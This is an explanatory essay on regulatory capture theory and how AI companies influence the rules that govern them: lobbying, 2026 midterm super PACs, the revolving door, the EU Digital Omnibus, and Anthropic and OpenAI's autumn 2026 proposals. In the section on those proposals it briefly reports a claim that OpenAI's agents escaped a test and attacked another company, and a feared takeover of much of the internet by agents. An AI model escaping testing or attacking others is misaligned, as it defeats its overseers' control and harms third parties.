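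Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until the 1980s, comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and by 1971 it had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Flights between states cost much more per mile than flights within a state, which the board didn't control. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies in general had been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". But Carpenter and Moss say that even here, proof that the airlines' actions caused the board's decisions "remains elusive".

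Stigler had a much looser standard. In a later note he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so if a rule benefits large firms, one may infer that it was meant to. Carpenter showed in a 2004 mathematical paper that this doesn't follow. An honest drug regulator might have thirty years of records on one company and none on a start-up. It can be more confident about the older company's next drug, so it approves that drug sooner. This gives the older company a lasting advantage that nobody intended and that the company didn't seek.

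The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, were so expensive to comply with that many smaller banks left the market, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). That helped the large banks, but it isn't evidence that they wrote the rules. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed".

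### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Even if someone proves that an industry has captured a regulator, the public may still be better off with the regulator than without it. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this in a formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the damage from capture. If any net benefit is enough to justify the regulation, capture is strong when:

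*B* − *K* − *C* < 0

A safety rule might have benefits of 100 and costs of 40. If industry influence does damage of 30, the rule is weakly captured but still worth 30 to the public, which is better off keeping it. Damage of 70 would make the capture strong, leaving the public 10 worse off than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at most and that strong capture is rare. Their judgement rests on the literature and the case studies in their book, and nobody has counted captured agencies in a way that could settle the question.

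The industries Stigler described wanted more regulation because it kept rivals out. In corrosive capture, an industry instead gets an agency to weaken its rules, leave them unenforced or stop others from regulating. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than capture aimed at keeping out competitors, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and applies to many industries at once. Companies can unite more easily behind a request for lower costs than behind a rule that helps some of them and hurts others.

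The experts interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) were also more worried about weak AI rules than excessive ones, though most didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy.

Corrosive capture complicates the usual argument that capture justifies deregulation. Dickinson's case against AI-specific laws rests partly on Olson's logic, since companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. But if a company wants to be left alone, its influence may be the reason a rule doesn't exist. An agency that has suffered strong corrosive capture may need to be replaced with a tougher one, because abolishing it without a replacement could give the industry what it wanted.

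### How well the theory fits history

Stigler published his article shortly before the United States dismantled much of the regulation he had in mind. In an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Peltzman recalls working on a plan to deregulate trucking and railways as a White House economist in 1970–71. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the businesses that paid to ship goods did little, though they would have gained from lower prices. The leader of the House Republicans, Gerald Ford, then told the planners that most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts. The plan failed, much as Stigler would have predicted.

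Four years later Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months. By about 1980 every item on the old plan was law, and the lobby that had frightened Congress had largely fallen apart. Peltzman thinks the existing system had become too expensive to defend. Inflation made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was spending billions of dollars to cover the losses of bankrupt railways. Congress also deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most large carriers, with the main exception of United, opposed it.

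Peltzman's model can fit these events if we assume that high prices had started to lose politicians more votes. But if we treat every defeat for an industry as proof that the balance of votes had shifted, the theory is compatible with any outcome. It needs a way to measure the balance beforehand. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends. He thinks capture theory is better at explaining what happens in between. Industries often fight a new regulator, but once it exists they make sure it hears their views.

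Many rules didn't fit Stigler's account even when they were adopted. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the White House from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's "as a rule" claim a "fairy tale". One of his counterexamples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which car makers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein worked on many such rules, so he isn't a neutral judge of why officials adopt them, but the evidence that car makers opposed this one doesn't depend on his word. Carpenter adds that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", even though the laws made it harder for new companies to compete with them.

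Historians have also re-examined some well-known cases of supposed capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney predicted, not what the commission later did.

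In 1927 every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the Federal Radio Commission's decision not to open more of the airwaves to broadcasting. Later writers blamed the decision on the influence of existing stations, but Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence for this. A study of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill found that industry influenced the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction.

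Critics on the other side worry that Carpenter and Moss ask for too much proof. In the same collection, the business scholar Karthik Ramanna says that Stigler's kind of capture amounts to corruption when it can be firmly identified, and that few companies are stupid enough to leave the evidence. He also doubts that people with different ideologies will agree on the public interest well enough to say when policy has departed from it. A regulator who goes easy on cigarette makers might be captured by them, or might sincerely believe that adults should be free to smoke. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently the more common error.

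That is a sensible priority for scholars, who can wait for better evidence, but people deciding whether to trust a regulator usually can't. They may know that an agency's staff came from the industry and that its decisions keep favouring the same companies, yet have no record of what anyone offered or asked for. Such evidence falls well short of proof by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it is still a good reason to have someone else check the agency's work.

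## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

American lobbying disclosures show roughly what an AI company spends on lobbyists in Washington. Dinner conversations and job offers usually leave no public record, though they may matter more. Researchers have studied these less visible channels by interviewing people who work in AI policy and searching news reports.

### What insiders and reporters notice

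Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, mostly Americans who worked in Congress, universities and think tanks. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What the industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shapes which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies, holds private meetings and hosts social events | 13 |
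| Academic capture | Influences researchers whose work guides officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or releases it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

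Donations came low on the list, but these interviews took place in early 2024, before the AI industry had its own campaign groups. One expert correctly expected donations to matter more later. The counts also don't measure how often a channel changed a rule. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Company lobbyists would know more about which channels work, although they might not disclose it.

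In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances of these patterns.

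That total depends heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers shared but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. Ignoring or stretching existing law was among the most common patterns, but the team selected Reuters stories partly by searching headlines for words such as "antitrust", which probably brought in more stories about alleged lawbreaking.

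The 249 instances of influence can't be read as a count of regulatory capture, because they include cases where a company lobbied for a weaker rule and lost. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't link the patterns to regulatory outcomes from their results. Their list is more useful as a guide to which patterns to look for.

### Lobbying and meetings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. This total is less than 0.3% of the $13 billion Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and excludes lobbying by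 Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more influence. A company may hire more lobbyists because it is losing. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and both parties were criticising the companies. Adding up the three companies' spending also hides their disagreements, as POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight.

Lobbying mainly gives companies time with officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials practically have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Other groups get much less time. Wei and colleagues cite counts by two campaign groups, Public Citizen and Corporate Europe Observatory. In 2023 industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington and accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI. Both groups criticize corporate lobbying,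 but readers can check their figures against public records.

Those records don't show what anyone said in the meetings. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Companies can also leave opposition to trade associations, which generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. An official who hears the same objection from an association and several of its members may think the whole industry shares it.

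The leading companies can also reach the president directly. On the day of the September accord, the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI met Trump at the White House. The same day, Trump's aides launched a government AI tool at an event whose programme listed Google, SpaceX and Meta among the sponsors, The Straits Times reported. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show who proposed making the accord voluntary.

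### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. Before the 2024 election, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump, according to Birhane and colleagues. The voluntary accord may not have been a return for these donations, since Trump may have preferred light regulation anyway and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the same White House meeting although he had given $1 million to a group that wants stricter rules.

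Public First is one of two networks that brought AI money into the 2026 congressional elections. Both run super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and the Brockmans are also among its biggest donors, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By April it had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

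WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the rival network, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the support at $19 million by including other groups. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies after his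 win that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

Its overall record looked much better. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office counted 28 candidates backed by the network, of whom 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs. But a committee can raise its success rate by backing people who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC network claimed a success rate of about 92%. That network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

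Candidates backed by AI money also did poorly in November's competitive races. Leading the Future spent the most in these races on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. This fits Peltzman's model, in which politicians do less for an industry when helping it loses them more votes.

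But election results only partly measure what the money achieved. Late in the campaign, Sledge found that just 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Money spent on a safe seat doesn't change who wins, but the winner may remember it. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody can yet compare how members with and without this support vote on AI.

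The threat of spending may also influence legislators before any money is spent. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Spending records won't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was.

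The split in the industry offers some protection, because a legislator attacked by one network can hope for help from the other. It also makes it harder for either side to claim that it speaks for all AI companies. But this only works when the companies disagree. If a rule would burden OpenAI and Anthropic equally, neither would have much reason to spend money defending it.

### Officials who change sides

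Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and, according to Wei and colleagues, known for criticising the technology industry. After leaving office, he became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, the French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the US, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

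A former official knows how a law gets written and whom to call. The prospect of such a job could also keep people still in government quiet, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. But the two cases don't show that either man favoured his future employer while in office. O had been a critic of the industry, and the final AI Act still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Better evidence comes from patent examination. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, which found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI regulator would have to make many similar decisions before anyone could test it the same way. Experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters so far. Two said it wasn't a major problem yet, while another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

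In the articles they studied, Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still owned part of a company while in office. Owning a stake seems more worrying than taking a job after leaving office, because the official gains or loses money as soon as the company does.

Companies also pay for some staff who work inside government, including technical advisers in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to attempt "the most extreme" forms of regulation. Industry influence could explain this, but so could advisers noticing that a proposal wouldn't work. It would be easier to tell which if the government paid the advisers.

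### Relying on the industry's knowledge

A regulator who wants to be strict may still not know what to ask. The experts complained that developers choose what to disclose. OpenAI, for example, released less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The former staffer also said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where an official is at a disadvantage, like someone disputing military statistics with the military. Groups that could speak about workers or civil rights may then have little to add, even though the rule will affect the people they represent.

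The industry's help can still be useful. The staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited their employer. Congress needs its own experts to separate the two.

In the United States, companies also supply information through public comments on proposed rules and other official requests. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI, using language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities about 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses.

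Companies did not offer regulators superior evidence in these comments. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. A company can leave the detailed legal argument to its association, so counting only companies' own comments understates the evidence the industry supplies.

Tran and colleagues also found that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for about 55% of all citations that organisations made to their own work. They included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. A regulator who relied on the comments would see a lot of evidence from a few sources, whichever side they were on.

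The study cannot show whether any of this changed officials' minds, partly because many of the requests had not led to a regulation. Other research on American rulemaking is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often discuss a comment to protect a rule from legal challenge, so a citation doesn't prove that the commenter influenced the rule.

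### Who pays for outside research

Officials who distrust a company's evidence may turn to academics, but many academics also depend on the industry. Few universities can afford the computing power for research on large models. Wei and colleagues describe companies funding laboratories and professorships, and Birhane and colleagues write that some researchers receive company salaries while publishing under a university's name.

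As the former staffer pointed out, companies can support researchers who already agree with them, so they don't need to ask anyone to change a conclusion. Suppose ten economists study whether a safety rule would slow innovation, and five conclude that it would. If a company pays for larger teams and better data for those five, officials will see more and better work on that side, even if all ten economists are honest.

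This funding also reaches people who study the harms of AI. One researcher described being at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in AI, and asking a group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind. A large share had. Large technology companies sponsor the conference, but Birhane and colleagues published their own highly critical paper there, so industry money clearly doesn't silence everyone.

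Neither paper compares the conclusions of AI researchers with and without industry funding, so the size of any bias remains uncertain. Both cite evidence from tobacco and other industries as a warning. Funding from elsewhere isn't neutral either, so a field is safer with several kinds of funder than with one. Birhane and colleagues' laboratory, for example, receives money from foundations, some of which have views on how governments should treat technology companies.

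### Safety institutes that need permission

Britain and the United States have tried to reduce their reliance on company claims by creating government institutes that test AI models. But these institutes need the companies' consent to access the models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. Birhane and colleagues note that the British government has delayed its promised AI bill.

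If an institute finds a serious flaw in a model and wants to publish it, the developer could respond by giving its testers two days with the next model instead of two weeks. The testers know this even if nobody threatens them, and they may soften the report so that they can keep testing. The developer also has reasons to cooperate, since testing may reveal a dangerous flaw before criminals find it, and refusing a test could look bad. Tests that depend on the developer's consent are therefore still useful, but the institute is least certain of access after a dispute with the developer, when it needs access most.

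The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission therefore doesn't have to stay on good terms with the developer to get access, though it still needs people who can run the tests.

### Winning the public argument

Agenda-setting ranked first in Wei and colleagues' interviews, and companies often do it by arguing that regulation would have downsides. They tell officials that rules would help China win an AI race, or that a country must choose between safety and innovation. Birhane and colleagues found arguments they regarded as justifying regulatory capture in 49 of the 100 articles they studied. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it amounts to red tape, in 15.

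Some of these arguments may be right. A badly designed rule can slow useful research, and an official who changes her mind after hearing a good reason has not been captured. But it matters more whether she also heard from people with other views. Readers of the *New York Times*' AI coverage would mostly have heard from one side. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of that coverage in which 67% of quotes came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

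Companies can also shape the agenda by keeping a subject off it, which spares them from having to argue about it. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generating text and images draws attention away from uses of AI in policing, surveillance and war.

The industry's message has had less success with ordinary voters. TechNet, a trade association, spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI, and Meta ran a multimillion-dollar campaign presenting data centres as good for farming towns. The polls and the ballot measures of 2026 suggest many people weren't convinced. Officials may be more receptive because they are responsible for economic growth and meet the companies more often.

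### Did industry capture the EU's Digital Omnibus?

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

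In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause within days, but in November it proposed a delay very similar to what the companies had asked for. This looks like a strong case of corrosive capture, but to count as one it has to meet all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

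It is hard to say whether the delay went against the public interest. A rejected job applicant has to wait another 16 months for protections against a faulty screening program. But the European standards bodies had missed their original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Without those standards, careful companies might have spent heavily on the wrong tests while careless ones did little. A short delay tied to the standards could have served the public, and the Commission's first proposal did tie the new dates to them.

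Policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, although companies got less than the two-year delay they had asked for. Late technical standards can't explain all of the Commission's proposal, which would also have ended a duty to register certain systems that their developers had judged not to be high-risk. Companies can register a system without a technical standard. But the final law also tightened the rules by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

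The companies' letter was certainly deliberate, but it is much harder to show that it caused much of the change. Between the letter and the proposal, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that Europe was losing competitiveness, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Birhane and colleagues point out that in October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had previously spoken of "simplification", openly called for deregulation. Any of these pressures might have produced a delay without the letter.

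They weren't all independent of the industry, however. In January 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said he would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments that went after American companies. Even the late standards might be partly the industry's doing. One European expert suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies could be deliberately slowing AI standards bodies, but that is one person's suspicion, and writing standards for a new technology is slow anyway. The best places to check would be the minutes of the standards committees and the Commission's internal drafts. Without such evidence, the Digital Omnibus is a plausible but unproven case of regulatory capture.

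## When leading AI companies ask to be regulated

The companies that signed the letter about the EU's AI Act wanted to delay its rules, but in 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for new rules. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Congress to let the government block dangerous models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) concluded that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Both explanations could be right, because a company can expect to profit from a rule that it also believes would prevent a disaster.

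### Raising rivals' costs

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests, hire auditors and file reports, at a cost of $20 million a year regardless of size. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it complying, while a company with $40 million would spend 50% and probably close or sell itself to a larger one.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Whether it gains depends on how much business it takes from them. If the law drives out one competitor with $40 million in revenue and half of that competitor's customers move to the large company, the large company's revenue rises by $20 million. At 30 cents of profit per extra dollar, it makes $6 million, much less than the $20 million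 it spends on compliance. If the law drives out ten such competitors, the extra profit is $60 million and the large company ends up $40 million ahead.

Regulation that imposes a fixed cost does not help a leading AI developer against its main competitors, which are other leading developers. Google can pay $20 million as easily as OpenAI can. A company has a stronger motive to ask for such regulation if it fears many small competitors, such as firms that adapt free open-weight models for business customers.

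### Bootleggers and Baptists

Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind many rules "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists in the American South wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban too, because it closed the legal shops for a day. A politician could accept help from both groups and mention only the Baptists' reasons.

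The bootleggers' support can affect what kind of rule the Baptists get, though it doesn't make the Baptists wrong. A ban on drinking on Sundays would have suited the Baptists at least as well as a ban on selling, and it would have ruined the bootleggers' best day for sales. Looking at details on which the two groups would disagree can therefore help show whose preference the rule follows.

Critics on the left and right say AI companies seek regulation for their own benefit. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too mild a word, because big business is "the father of the regulations". But someone can sincerely support a regulation and also profit from it. Amodei was working on the risks of AI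 by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes those risks worse, but notes that Anthropic wants to slow the race while it is winning.

### Exempting small developers

Legislators can remove the advantage by exempting small companies. If the $20 million rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the $40 million company would pay nothing.

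California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

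A threshold makes a company's costs jump suddenly. In the example, a company with $499 million in revenue would owe $20 million as soon as it earned $2 million more. If it kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would have to reach about $600 million in revenue before growing was worthwhile. It might prefer to stay small, or to split in two if the law didn't count affiliates' revenue.

Revenue-based exemptions can also leave out dangerous developers, because a start-up can raise $2 billion before it has sold anything. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring such a start-up to report incidents once it has trained a large enough model. But VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates reply to Sacks that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

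A further weakness of thresholds based on computing is that developers try to use less of it to save money, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out. Banks, by contrast, want to grow into the size categories of the Dodd-Frank law. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. If the official count leaves out the large model's training, a capable small model can fall below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds this loophole in the counting method recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such thresholds as "currently one of the best options available" for picking out models that need scrutiny.

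The threshold therefore has to change over time. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California that a threshold could come to cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should cover, or both, and that legislators tend not to include a way to update it. Under SB 53, the state's technology department will recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that many exemptions fail to protect small developers. That may be true, but a revenue threshold would also exempt well-funded start-ups with few sales, the kind that venture capital firms tend to own.

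### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His essay of 12 September proposed three steps:

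1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Eleven weeks later, after the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a slower pace for the most capable models. It would also set a "speed limit", making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. To slow the most capable models, Amodei had considered capping the computing used for research, but now preferred to have an agency block models that pass a capability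 threshold without matching safeguards, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Government could then stop a model before anyone outside the company had used it, which Parekh thinks comes close to a licence to train.

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI memo of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, was much vaguer. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI can be relative to people, and prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

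They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each word or piece of a word), then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and better models score lower. The score depends on the text, so companies that choose their own test texts could get whatever ranking they liked. Even if every company used the same text, somebody would have to decide which score is too good.

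### Sacks's objection

Sacks wrote that the rules in Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had already criticised a bill drafted by Anthropic for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

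Such a threshold would reach developers who spend roughly $14 million or more on computing. This estimate assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time, or about 7 million hours.

| Operations in training | Where the figure comes from | Rough cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill | $14 million |
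| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | Leading models in 2026 | $1.4 billion |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, but they support Sacks on this point. Plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million, and more of them will pass the threshold as chips get cheaper. His objection applies less to the idea of regulating frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, aimed its proposal at systems that only five to ten American companies could afford to build. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Amodei has also said repeatedly that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Congress could act on that by raising the threshold.

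### A bill both too heavy and too light

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The next day Sacks complained that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

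So critics accused Anthropic of asking for rules that were both too heavy and too light. The complaints are compatible, because Sacks objected to how many companies the bill covered, while the safety advocates objected to how little the government could do to any of them. A dominant company might like that combination. Its small competitors would have to pay for compliance, and the government would rarely block a release, a step that could cost a leader billions. But Republicans controlled Congress and the president had called fears about AI a hoax, so Anthropic may innocently have written the strongest bill it thought could pass.

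The November essay proposed the opposite on each point the safety advocates had criticized. Government agencies, or third parties they licensed, would test models. The government could block a training run without proving imminent danger, and federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", strongly agreed with the last two points.

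Anthropic may have been responding to its critics or to the election results. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want an AI bill. An essay also commits a company to less than a bill does, since nobody can enforce it, so Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of what it wants.

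### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's second step, an agreement among competitors, could be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. According to Lawfare, a court that treated a joint pause in AI development as such an agreement would find it illegal "per se", without weighing its benefits. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

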